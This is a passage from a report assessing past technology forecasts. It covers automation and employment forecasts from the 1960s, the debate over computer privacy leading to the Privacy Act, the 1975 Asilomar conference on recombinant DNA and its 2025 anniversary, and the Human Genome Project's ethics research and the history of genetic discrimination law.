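Companies did cut layers of management in the 1980s. *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (1993) cites an estimate that information technology had eliminated about two million management jobs by 1988. It also cites a new forecast by Drucker that middle management would shrink by more than 60% in the next decade. This forecast was wrong too. According to Dawn's *Rise of the managers* (2016), the number of American managers, supervisors and their support staff grew by 90% between 1983 and 2014, while total employment grew by about 45%. Some of that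 growth probably reflects grander job titles, but it is hard to reconcile with the decline Drucker forecast.

Leavitt and Whisler assumed that top managers would control the computers. Top managers who did often used them to reduce the number of middle managers, but where departments controlled their own computers, middle managers tended to use them to increase their own numbers.

### The Triple Revolution

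In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the student activist Tom Hayden sent President Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) argued that cybernation would allow almost unlimited production with less and less human labour. Most people got their income from jobs, so without jobs they would be unable to buy what the machines made.

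The committee noted that official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% since 1960, and thought that over eight million people wanted work but had none, twice the official count. Private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957 to 1962 through its own efforts. The committee expected the private sector to create no significant number of jobs in the coming years, and proposed that the government guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

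The sociologist Daniel Bell replied in The New York Review of Books in August 1965. He accepted that unemployment was a serious problem but denied that automation had caused it. Output per hour had risen by 3% a year since the war, up from 2% before it, but the largest gains came from farming, as surplus workers left the land. In manufacturing, where automation should have had the most effect, output per hour had risen by only 2.5% a year. Bell also described a survey of 1,325,000 federal employees, whose agencies had bought many computers. Over three years the computers had displaced 1,628 of them, and at most 2% of those, or about 33 people, had lost their jobs.

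Bell himself thought unemployment came from weak demand, with people, firms and the government not buying enough to keep everyone at work. If the problem were instead that workers lacked the right skills, more government spending would not help, and he noticed that some conservatives had taken up the automation argument for that reason.

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, predicted in *The Shape of Automation* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do, yet he expected full employment to continue. He reasoned that machines cost money to build and run, so an economy gains by using them where their advantage over people is greatest and employing people elsewhere. In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, Simon pointed out that unemployment was below 4% after half a century of rapid technical progress. He thought people should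 worry instead about population, poverty and nuclear weapons.

Simon was badly wrong about what machines could do by 1985 and right that work would remain. He was also too optimistic about incomes. He expected average family income to reach $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, but the actual 2006 figure, adjusted for inflation, was only about half his forecast.

### The commission's arithmetic

Congress set up a commission on automation in August 1964, with Bell and Reuther among its members. In *Technology and the American Economy*, the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress (1966) summed up its view as "technology eliminates jobs, not work".

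The commission's reasoning was mostly arithmetic. To keep unemployment steady, output has to grow as fast as output per hour and the labour force combined, less any fall in working hours. The commission expected output per hour to grow by 2.8% a year and the labour force by 1.9%, with hours falling by perhaps 0.3%, so total output would have to grow by 2.8 + 1.9 − 0.3, or 4.4%, a year.

From 1953 to 1960 output grew by only 2.4% a year, and unemployment rose. The commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have prevented the rise. After 1960 growth reached about 4.6% a year, helped by a large tax cut in 1964. Unemployment fell from 5.1% when Congress passed the law creating the commission to 4.0% when the commission finished. Reuther and four other members supported the report but regretted its lack of urgency.

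In December 1966 a reviewer in The New York Review of Books imagined a similar commission for horses in 1907. Horses had been working shorter hours and eating more oats for years, so the commission would have expected those trends to continue. Then cars, trucks and tractors arrived, and no amount of government spending could have saved the horses' jobs. The reviewer did not expect voters to let this happen to people, but criticized the actual commission for ignoring how machines might change the division of income between workers and owners.

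### Who lost

The commission forecast the mix of occupations very accurately:

| Share of US employment | 1964 | 1975, projected | 1975, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar workers | 44.2% | 48.3% | 49.8% |
| Blue-collar workers | 36.3% | 33.7% | 33.0% |
| Service workers | 13.2% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Farm workers | 6.3% | 3.9% | 3.5% |

Its projections assumed 3% unemployment, and the actual rate in 1975 was 8.5%. But the high rate followed a jump in oil prices and government efforts to control inflation. Unemployment has fallen and risen many times since, with no lasting upward trend.

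The Triple Revolution committee was wrong about the number of jobs. Private employers added about 15 million in the ten years after the memorandum. The government did not avert the predicted job losses by following the committee's advice. It never adopted the proposed guaranteed income, and unemployment fell through the ordinary measures that the committee had said could not work.

Some fears about particular jobs were premature. Manufacturing employment kept growing until 1979, when it reached about 19.5 million, and then fell below 12 million by 2010. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013) cites the economist Robert Heilbroner's warning that machines threatened the sorting, filing and checking done in offices. Clerical work instead grew quickly through the 1970s and began to lose ground only in the 1980s, at least fifteen years after the warning.

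The committee was more accurate about who would suffer. It named Black workers and people with little education as the most vulnerable, and it noticed that official figures omitted those who had stopped looking for work. Black unemployment fell in the late 1960s but stayed at about twice the white rate for decades. The share of American men aged 25 to 54 who were working or looking for work fell from about 97% in 1964 to about 89% by the 2020s. The pay gap between college and high-school graduates roughly doubled between 1980 and 2010. Computers were only one cause of these changes, along with imports and weaker unions.

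The commission did not foresee that pay would fall. It had promised that managing demand would secure "adequate incomes" for people with reasonably attractive skills, but the inflation-adjusted hourly pay of ordinary American workers fell by more than a tenth between 1973 and the mid-1990s. The reviewer's question about how the gains would be divided proved more useful than the argument over whether work would disappear.

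### One government computer

As one remedy, the commission proposed a national computer system to match people with jobs. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM and a member of the commission, dissociated himself from recommendations involving computers because IBM sold computers. The system would have needed files on millions of workers, and Congress was alarmed by a similar idea that same year.

In 1965 a committee of economists led by Richard Ruggles of Yale proposed a federal data centre, soon known as the National Data Center. Government agencies kept their statistics on separate punched cards and tapes, and researchers could rarely combine them. The economists wanted figures about groups of people, but studying how schooling affects earnings, for example, requires matching each person's school and tax records. The centre would therefore need a way to identify individuals, which meant its computer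 could also produce a file on anyone.

Representative Cornelius Gallagher held hearings on the plan in July 1966. Witnesses warned that a childhood mistake could stay on someone's record for life, and that officials with access to all the records would have enormous power. Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, also warned that separate computers connected by telephone lines could become a national data bank even if nobody set out to build one. In 1968 Gallagher's committee urged the government not to proceed until it knew how to protect privacy, and the plan was dropped.

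The warning about a central data bank meets two of the three conditions for a self-defeating forecast, since Congress acted and the hearings show that it did so because of the warning. It is doubtful that the third condition, that the action prevented the harm, was met. The centre might have kept its records confidential, as the Census Bureau mostly has, and blocking it did not stop organisations from linking records in other ways. It is more accurate to say that the critics partly foresaw the problem, because they were right about linked files but wrong about where most of them would be.

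### From Westin to the Privacy Act

Alan Westin, a professor of public law at Columbia University, gave the debate its legal vocabulary in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967). He defined privacy as the claim of people and groups to decide for themselves when, how and to what extent others learn about them. Under this definition, even a true and harmless record can violate someone's privacy if it reaches the wrong person. Westin covered hidden microphones and personality tests as well as computers, and his concern extended beyond the government.

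The warnings came early enough to act on. *Databanks in a Free Society* (1972), Westin's later study with Michael Baker of 55 organisations that used computers, found that most had simply computerised their paper files and were not yet collecting more intrusive information than before.

In 1973 an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, chaired by the computer scientist Willis Ware, proposed five principles of fair information practice:

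- No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- People must be able to find out what a record contains about them and how the organisation uses it.
- People must be able to stop an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
- People must be able to correct their records.
- Organisations must make sure that their data are reliable enough for the intended use, and guard against misuse.

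Congress wrote much of what Ware's committee recommended into the Privacy Act of 1974. The Watergate scandal helped the act pass, since it had shown that a president's staff would try to use tax files against his opponents. The committee had also wanted rules for private organisations, but the act applied mainly to federal agencies. It let agencies share records for any "routine use" they had announced, and agencies interpreted that phrase broadly.

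### Pool's question

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool described what was coming most accurately, in an essay for *Toward the Year 2018*, a collection of forecasts that the Foreign Policy Association published in 1968. Pool expected computers to hold tax returns, hospital records, school transcripts, bank statements and credit ratings, and to exchange them over an international network. A researcher at a desk could then combine records of shop purchases with school records of people's intelligence and social security records of who was unemployed. Pool asked, "Will he have the legal right?" but said that his essay was not the place to answer.

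Pool correctly forecast both the mechanism and the timing. By 2018, companies were routinely combining purchase, location and credit records with data from online tracking.

In *Unforeseen: What 2018 Looked Like Fifty Years Ago*, Lepore (2019) called Pool the book's most prescient contributor but treated his refusal to answer as typical of the period. In her view, people built these machines "without worrying much about the consequences" because they assumed someone would find the answers by 2018. She told WSHU (2018) that she would ask historians, literature professors and activists the same questions instead of technologists.

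Her criticism applies more to the book than to the period. Gallagher had held his hearings two years before the book appeared, Westin had published one year before, and Congress partly answered Pool's question six years after. Many people worried, but mostly about the government, and the law they obtained barely covered a company that wanted to make Pool's cross-tabulation.

### Many databases and small machines

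Credit bureaus already kept records on tens of millions of Americans in the 1960s. Congress regulated them separately in the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, but other companies that collected personal data faced few federal rules. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission reported that one data broker had sorted nearly every American consumer using 3,000 categories. U.S. intelligence agencies acknowledged in a report released in 2023 that they buy this kind of data, so the government can now obtain from companies much of what Gallagher's witnesses feared it would collect itself. The fear of government collection also persists. In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to share unclassified records with one another.

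The debates of the 1960s also took little account of the personal computer, although some people had imagined one. Ludwig (1966) quotes the British industrialist Leon Bagrit on "personal computers" small enough to carry in a car. A study of 20 innovations for the automation commission found that the time from discovery to commercial use had fallen from 37 years early in the century to 14 years after 1945. The commission concluded that most technologies that would matter within a decade were already identifiable. Bell went further in The New York Review of Books, writing that no technology still unknown was likely to be important before 1985. By then millions of Americans were using computers built around the microprocessor, which had reached desktop computers about six years after its invention.

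Because of personal computers, both fears turned out differently than expected. Managers began to type their own letters and do their own calculations, so computers replaced some of their secretaries rather than the managers themselves, as many people had expected. Small businesses could keep databases that only a large organisation could have afforded in 1966. Sweden's Data Act of 1973, the first national law of its kind, had required a permit for every computerised register of personal information. This was practical while a country had a few thousand computers. By 1982 there were so many registers that Sweden dropped the permit requirement for most of them.

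## Recombinant DNA and the 1975 Asilomar conference

In 1974 a group of American biologists listed the dangers of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked colleagues around the world to stop some of these experiments. Norbert Wiener had warned about machines that other people were going to build. The biologists were better placed to act on their warning, because they and their colleagues were almost the only people doing the work.

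### Cutting and joining DNA

Bacteria make enzymes that cut DNA at particular short sequences. In 1972 a student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated one called EcoRI, which cuts the two strands at slightly different points and leaves a short single strand at each end. Any two pieces that EcoRI has cut have matching ends, so they stick together even if one came from a toad and the other from a bacterium.

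A researcher could use EcoRI to open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, and insert a foreign gene. The researcher then put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copied the gene each time it divided. Biologists usually chose *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) because they knew it well. The work worried people because many strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut.

The first alarm came in 1971, before EcoRI. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his team thought of putting the combined DNA into *E. coli*. The microbiologist Robert Pollack heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to object that if the bacteria escaped, they might settle in people's intestines and spread cancer genes (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). SV40 had already contaminated polio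 vaccine given to several million people, apparently without raising their cancer rates. Berg postponed the *E. coli* step.

### The pause

In June 1973 Boyer told a Gordon Conference, an informal research meeting, that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers, and the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, published the request in *Science*. The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

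Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, where such bacteria did not already have these traits. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. The eleven signatories also urged caution with animal DNA, which might contain sequences from tumour viruses, and called for an international meeting. They said they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

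Nobody could enforce the pause, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every scientist observed it.

### Four days in February

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California on February 24, 1975, along with 16 journalists and a few lawyers. The scientists soon began to quarrel. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked the panel on plasmids which of its members had handled bacteria that could cause an epidemic. The panel members admitted that they had too little experience. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter seven months earlier, now wanted to end the pause without the restrictions the panel proposed.

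Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, argued that researchers could resume the work by using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm. On the third evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, frightened the audience by describing what the courts might do to a scientist whose organism hurt someone. The organisers spent that night drafting a statement, and by lunchtime the next day all but four or five participants had voted for it.

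The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* matched the strictness of containment to the estimated risk of each experiment:

| Level of risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, cabinets for work that creates sprays | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
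| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, weakened hosts | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria |
| High | Air locks, showers, treated exhaust air, thoroughly tested hosts | Giving new drug resistance to a very dangerous microbe |

The organisers wanted scientists to defer some experiments that they considered too dangerous even at the highest containment level. These were experiments with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, with toxin genes, and with more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

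The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, had already set up an advisory committee, which adopted the Asilomar rules as interim policy the day after the conference ended. The NIH published its own guidelines in July 1976, with four levels of physical containment from P1 to P4. Scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their grants, and companies mostly followed them voluntarily.

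The first major relaxation came at the end of 1978, and by about 1982 local institutions handled most of the remaining oversight. LeRoy Walters, a former member of the advisory committee, wrote in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the whole process delayed research by two or three years at most.

### The score

The table scores the main dangers in the Berg letter and the Asilomar statement.

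| Danger | What came | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gut bacteria carrying virus genes spread cancer | No known case | False alarm |
| New plasmids spread drug resistance or toxins from laboratories | No known outbreak from this research | False alarm |
| Animal DNA carries hidden viruses into bacteria and then into people | No known case | False alarm |
| Foreign genes spread from laboratory bacteria through other species | No known harm | False alarm |
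| Large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture causes serious problems | Long disputes over crops, and deaths in gene-therapy trials | Partly foreseen |

Antibiotic resistance did become a serious problem, but mainly because people overused antibiotics and bacteria exchanged genes naturally. Doctors already knew about both causes in 1974. The origin of Covid-19 is still disputed. A laboratory accident is possible, but nobody has shown that the virus was engineered.

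In *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, Grace (2015) points out that the scientists who urged caution did not necessarily think harm was likely. A small chance of catastrophe can justify a pause, so the false alarms in the table do not prove that the pause was a mistake. The table's verdicts also depend on whether the scientists' precautions prevented any harm.

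### Was the danger real?

The lack of harm may mean that the scientists overestimated the danger, that containment worked, or that they were lucky.

There is strong evidence that the scientists at Asilomar overestimated the danger of the most common experiments. Most laboratories used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that came from a patient in the 1920s and had since adapted to life in laboratories. In June 1977, infectious disease specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that adding a piece of foreign DNA would not make K-12 cause epidemics. The same year, biologists discovered that animal genes contain stretches that a cell has to remove before it can use the genes. Bacteria cannot do this, so many animal genes would not work in them even if the bacteria escaped.

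The NIH also tested the danger directly. Its researchers chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, so that even a small risk should be detectable. They put the virus's complete genome into weakened *E. coli* and gave mice the live bacteria by mouth or injection. The mice did not become infected.

Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, measured how dangerous the virus's DNA was outside bacteria. Injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice, though a thousandth of a microgram or less could still infect them. Mice that ate micrograms of the DNA stayed healthy, so digestion gave a good deal of protection, at least against this virus.

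When the researchers put two copies of the polyoma genes end to end in a virus that infects bacteria and injected that virus into mice, some mice did become infected. A laboratory worker would be much more likely to swallow such a virus than to inject it.

The historian Susan Wright thinks the NIH designed these tests to reassure the public. Grist quotes the transcript of a planning meeting she studied, where one scientist said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology". Another admitted that using known disease-causing bacteria would make more scientific sense but be politically unhelpful. Wright also says the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal. That is hard to accept, because *Science* published the main polyoma results, including the infections, in 1979. But she is right that tests on a weak strain reveal little about what the same genes would do in a bacterium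 that thrives in people.

Containment explains the absence of disasters less well than overestimation of the risk does. Grace found that the specially disabled bacteria were less disabled than their designers believed. Dangerous microbes also escaped from laboratories in these years, but they were natural, not recombinant. In 1978, smallpox from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed a medical photographer. The best evidence against containment as the explanation is that no disasters followed in the 1980s, after the NIH had relaxed its rules and thousands of ordinary laboratories took up the work. Since 1982, people with diabetes have injected insulin from recombinant *E. coli*, which manufacturers grow in huge tanks.

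It was reasonable at first to worry that recombinant DNA research had avoided harm only by luck. By late 1977 scientists had completed more than 250 studies without any sign of harm. But if each study had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the chance of completing 250 without one would still have been 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%, so the record was weak evidence that the work was safe. Any cancers caused by the work might also have taken decades to appear. After fifty years and an enormous number of experiments, luck no longer plausibly explains the safety of routine work.

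But this reassurance applies only to experiments that people have done many times. In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile reported that they had added a mouse gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox. The altered virus killed mice that were normally resistant to it, and even some vaccinated ones. Berg's committee was wrong about ordinary cloning in K-12, but the mousepox result supports its general fear that adding a gene could unexpectedly make a microbe more dangerous. The decision to defer work on the most dangerous microbes may therefore have prevented some harm, although nobody has the evidence to call the committee's warning a self-defeating forecast.

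### Weapons and human beings

The organisers deliberately kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. They had already thought about the second. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how Berg and about eighty others at a 1971 summer school in Sicily talked until midnight about the prospects and hazards of genetic engineering.

One of the Asilomar working groups warned about military uses and recommended an international ban. The Biological Weapons Convention came into effect on March 26, 1975, a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*), and had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty but secretly expanded its weapons programme, and its scientists engineered disease-causing bacteria to resist antibiotics. The Berg letter had asked scientists to postpone this kind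 of experiment because of the risk of accidents.

Engineered biological weapons have so far been less important than many people feared. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that natural organisms remained more promising as weapons, and that worry about engineered ones had probably distracted people from natural ones. The working group foresaw the military interest, but the final statement did not mention it.

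The public was more interested in genetically altering people than in gut bacteria. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* quotes The New York Times in 1975 on the prospect of "armies of obedient slaves", which have not appeared. Genetic treatment of patients arrived fairly soon. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried it without permission on two patients with an inherited blood disease. Doctors at the NIH carried out the first authorised treatment in 1990, and in 1999 a relatively healthy teenager, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a trial. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos.

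### Patents, crops and distrust

The Asilomar statement also did not address who would own the technology. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces both the safety fears and the commercial hopes to experiments that Berg's own students planned. Berg already knew about the patent application, so the organisers did not need unusual foresight to anticipate the ownership problem.

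Ananda Chakrabarty of General Electric also attended the Asilomar meeting. In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that he could patent a bacterium he had altered to break down oil. The Bayh-Dole Act, passed the same year, made it much easier for universities to own inventions the government had paid for. Walters reports that American companies spent $6.2 billion on health research in 1986, slightly less than the federal government. In 1995 they spent $18.6 billion, while the government spent $13.4 billion. Biologists who had once freely shared materials now often had patents to protect and shares in companies.

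Crops received a few words in the single sentence about large-scale use. Marken argues in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the 1975 participants largely equated containment with safety. That approach doesn't work for modified crops, which farmers have to grow outdoors. Companies began selling such crops widely in the mid-1990s. Better laboratory containment would not have settled the arguments that followed, which were about labels, seed patents and the power of a few companies, as well as safety.

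Other people did warn the scientists about distrust. The activist group Science for the People sent the meeting an open letter arguing that biologists could not regulate this work wisely alone and that the public had to take part. The participants received copies but did not formally discuss it. The lawyers told the participants that the government would insist on a say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT, then appointed a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. The board let the work continue under extra safeguards. Members of Congress drafted bills to regulate the research. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981, estimated that the controversy took up at least half his time between 1976 and 1978.

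### The argument over the narrow agenda

Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who took part in the meeting, complained that year that it had given "no explicit consideration" to the wider social and ethical implications (Inf'OGM, 2025). The historian Charles Weiner wrote that the participants had concentrated "on the means, not the ends" (quoted in GMWatch, 2025).

Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, thought the agenda suited the people who set it. They assessed experiments they wanted to do, and so ignored commercial and other uses outside universities. J. Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies the relationship between science and democracy, has extended this criticism to the later use of Asilomar as a model. He argues that treating it as one lets scientists decide which risks count and leaves the public to respond after the important choices have been made.

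Grace's case study gives some support to these critics. Many participants wanted to avoid outside regulation, and Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe while worrying about other people's. The organisers invited nearly all the participants for their expertise in molecular biology, so most participants stood to gain from ending the pause.

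Berg and Baltimore reply that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. Biologists could expect experiments to settle whether a bacterium would survive in the gut, but not whether anyone should alter a human embryo. Berg and Baltimore cite stem-cell research, where a similar approach failed because the main disagreements were moral.

Their reply is convincing as a defence of a four-day meeting. The participants barely agreed on containment, and one shouted on the last morning that the organisers had "prostituted" his group's report. If they had also debated weapons and human embryos, they would probably have failed to agree on any rules. But their reply does not explain why nobody organised a second meeting on the other subjects.

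The NIH committee later filled part of the gap. It added more members from outside science in late 1978, and in the mid-1980s it began preparing for public reviews of proposals to put new genes into patients. Its task was narrow at first and widened once people trusted it. There was no such forum for patents, and by the time biologists were debating their effects in public, universities and companies depended on income from them.

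### The 2025 meeting and mirror bacteria

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to mark the conference's fiftieth anniversary, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The agenda was much wider than in 1975 and included the combination of AI with biology, synthetic cells, and organisms designed for release. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that the participants published 27 statements, which they called "entreaties". Each needed signatures from only 30 people, about a tenth of those present, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. The 1975 participants had produced one document that funders could turn into rules the next day.

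Some campaigners and academics objected to the new Asilomar conference despite its wider agenda. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) describes an open statement in which they said the meeting lacked the democratic legitimacy to make policy.

Some of the participants discussed the danger of mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, but living things build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each ingredient. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making one. Antibodies and antibiotics might not work against it, and the viruses and other microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and crops.

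The warning about mirror life came much earlier in that technology's development than the Berg letter did in recombinant DNA's. Berg and his colleagues were worried about experiments that laboratories could already do, and Grace found little sign that anyone at Asilomar planned for dangers more than fifteen years away. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) reports an estimate that a mirror cell is still 10 to 30 years off and says no group is known to be trying to build one. The United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to build one was growing, since researchers had already made mirror enzymes that can copy mirror genetic material.

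The harmless outcome of recombinant DNA is a weak reason to dismiss the new warning about mirror bacteria. Biologists learned that K-12 was safe by growing it and feeding it to animals. They can test how immune cells react to individual mirror molecules, but they cannot test a whole mirror bacterium without first making one. A ban on mirror cells alone would disrupt little research now, because nobody can make them. Deciding which of the earlier steps to restrict is harder, because mirror proteins last longer in the body than ordinary ones and could make useful drugs.

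## Official programmes on the ethics of genomics and nanotechnology

The organisers of Asilomar kept most social questions off their agenda. Fifteen years later, the American government began paying scholars to study such questions as part of the Human Genome Project, the international effort that mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. It then funded similar studies of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices about 1 to 100 nanometres across (a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick).

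### Watson's set-aside

James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, was the first head of the genome project at the NIH. At a press conference in October 1988, a reporter's question prompted him to promise 3 to 5% of the project's budget for research on its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). According to *Self-Critical Federal Science*, he made the decision on his own.

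Watson may have had other motives. Lori Andrews, a law professor who later chaired the programme's working group, reported that he said he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) repeats her story, along with the view that the money was a political tax he was willing to pay. Andrews had quarrelled with the project's leaders by the time she told the story, so her account should be read with some caution.

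The Department of Energy, which funded the Human Genome Project with the NIH, set aside 3% of its genome budget for research on ethics after Senator Al Gore pressed it to. In 1993 Congress required the NIH to spend at least 5% of its genome budget on such research. The NIH programme grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $22 million in 2020.

### The list of 1990

Nancy Wexler, a psychologist whose mother had Huntington's disease, chaired the working group that wrote the first list of priorities. The list appeared as an appendix to the Human Genome Project's five-year plan, NIH and DOE's *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990). The group worried mainly that tests for a disease would arrive before treatments, and that in between, people could lose jobs or insurance over an illness they did not yet have and could not prevent.

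The list has nine topics. The table leaves out the ninth, on free will and the concept of disease, because no event could show whether that problem had arisen. It also splits two of the other topics.

| Concern | What came | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers, employers, schools and others treat people unfairly because of their genes | Real cases, but fewer than people feared | Partly foreseen |
| The criminal justice system uses genetic information unfairly | Police searched family-tree databases for suspects' relatives | Partly foreseen |
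| Test results cause stigma and distress | Some people suffered, but most studies found little lasting distress | Partly foreseen |
| Researchers use samples without proper consent | The Havasupai tribe won a settlement over this in 2010 | Foreseen |
| People lose control of their genetic data | Hackers took customers' data from a testing company, which later went bankrupt | Partly foreseen |
| Tests arrive without treatments | A direct test for Huntington's came in 1993, and there is still no cure | Foreseen |
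| Genetic information affects decisions about having children | Prenatal screening became routine, and clinics began screening embryos | Foreseen |
| Doctors lack training and tests vary in quality | Many doctors felt unprepared, and laboratories disagreed about the same variants | Foreseen |
| People revive eugenics or misuse behavioural genetics | Extremists cited genetic studies, but mass sterilisation programmes did not return | Partly foreseen |
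| Patents restrict access | One company's patents kept rivals from selling breast-cancer gene tests in the US until 2013 | Foreseen |

Five of the ten concerns count as foreseen and none is a clear false alarm, which is a better record than that of any earlier inventory in this report. But Wexler's group wrote a research agenda made up mostly of headings, and a heading such as "consent issues" can hardly turn out to be wrong. Some of the problems were also already familiar; the group itself pointed to the unwanted consequences of earlier screening for the sickle-cell trait.

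The group did not foresee that the data would be unrepresentative. The five-year plan promised a sequence "representative of humans in general", but roughly four in five participants in the studies that later linked genes to diseases were of European descent. Predictions based on those studies therefore work less well for everyone else.

### How common was genetic discrimination?

Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) in 2008. The law bars health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums or refuse coverage, and bars employers from using it in decisions about staff. With a few exceptions, employers may not ask for it. Genetic information includes a person's test results, their relatives' test results, and the family's medical history.

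Few people have used the law. The EEOC, the federal agency that handles complaints of discrimination at work, received 201 GINA complaints in 2010 and 361 in 2023, when it received 81,055 complaints of all kinds (EEOC, 2025). From 2016 to 2020, GINA complaints made up at most 0.65% of all complaints in any year (EEOC, *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act (GINA) Charge Data*, 2021).

Many of the complaints that reached court had little to do with genes. Areheart and Roberts, in *GINA, Big Data, and the Future of Employee Privacy*, examined 184 federal decisions up to June 2018 and found 48 separate cases with a plausible claim. None involved an employer punishing someone over a genetic test result. The law has mostly protected privacy instead. A jury awarded $2.2 million to workers in Georgia whose employer had tested their DNA to find out who was defecating in its warehouse. Dollar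 General paid $1 million to settle a case in which it had, among other things, made 498 job applicants reveal their relatives' illnesses.

The title of Bloomberg Law's *Genetic Bias Law Has Worked Perfectly, or Maybe Not at All* (2020) reflects how hard it is to judge the warning about genetic discrimination. If the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) deterred employers and insurers, the warning helped prevent the harm it predicted, but if they had little interest in genes anyway, it was closer to a false alarm.

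Evidence from before the law favours the second explanation, at least for health insurance. In 2000, Mark Hall and Stephen Rich compared American states with and without their own genetic discrimination laws. In both groups, they found almost no well-documented cases of health insurers using genetic tests on people without symptoms. But few people had taken such tests by then, and insurers might have started using them once they became cheaper. Some employers were also interested in genetic testing. In 2001, the EEOC sued a railway company, Burlington Northern Santa Fe, for secretly running genetic tests on the blood of workers who had reported wrist injuries.

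Life insurance is a useful comparison because GINA does not cover it. *Genetic discrimination and life insurance* (Joly, Ngueng Feze and Simard, 2013) reviewed 33 studies from several countries. Fourteen concluded that discrimination existed and was a concern, sixteen that it was rare, and three found none. Most had weak methods, and many relied on people's own accounts. The more careful studies were no more reassuring, since four of the eight that described a formal check on their findings called discrimination a concern. Insurers seem to use genetic information when the law lets them, so GINA has probably prevented some harm, but the fear was much larger than any problem documented so far.

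GINA has gaps besides life insurance. *Cancer Genetic Predisposition and Clinical Applications* lists disability and long-term care insurance, employers with fewer than 15 workers, and people who already have symptoms. Areheart and Roberts add that in most states, banks, landlords and schools may use genetic information. An employer can also adopt a rule that happens to exclude people with certain genes, because the law covers only intentional discrimination.

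The warning itself did harm, because people refused useful tests for fear of what an insurer might do. Congress passed the law partly for this reason. According to *Polygenic risk scores in the clinic*, the prospect of discrimination still puts some people off learning their risks, although there is little evidence that such discrimination is widespread.

### Cousins, police and a bankruptcy

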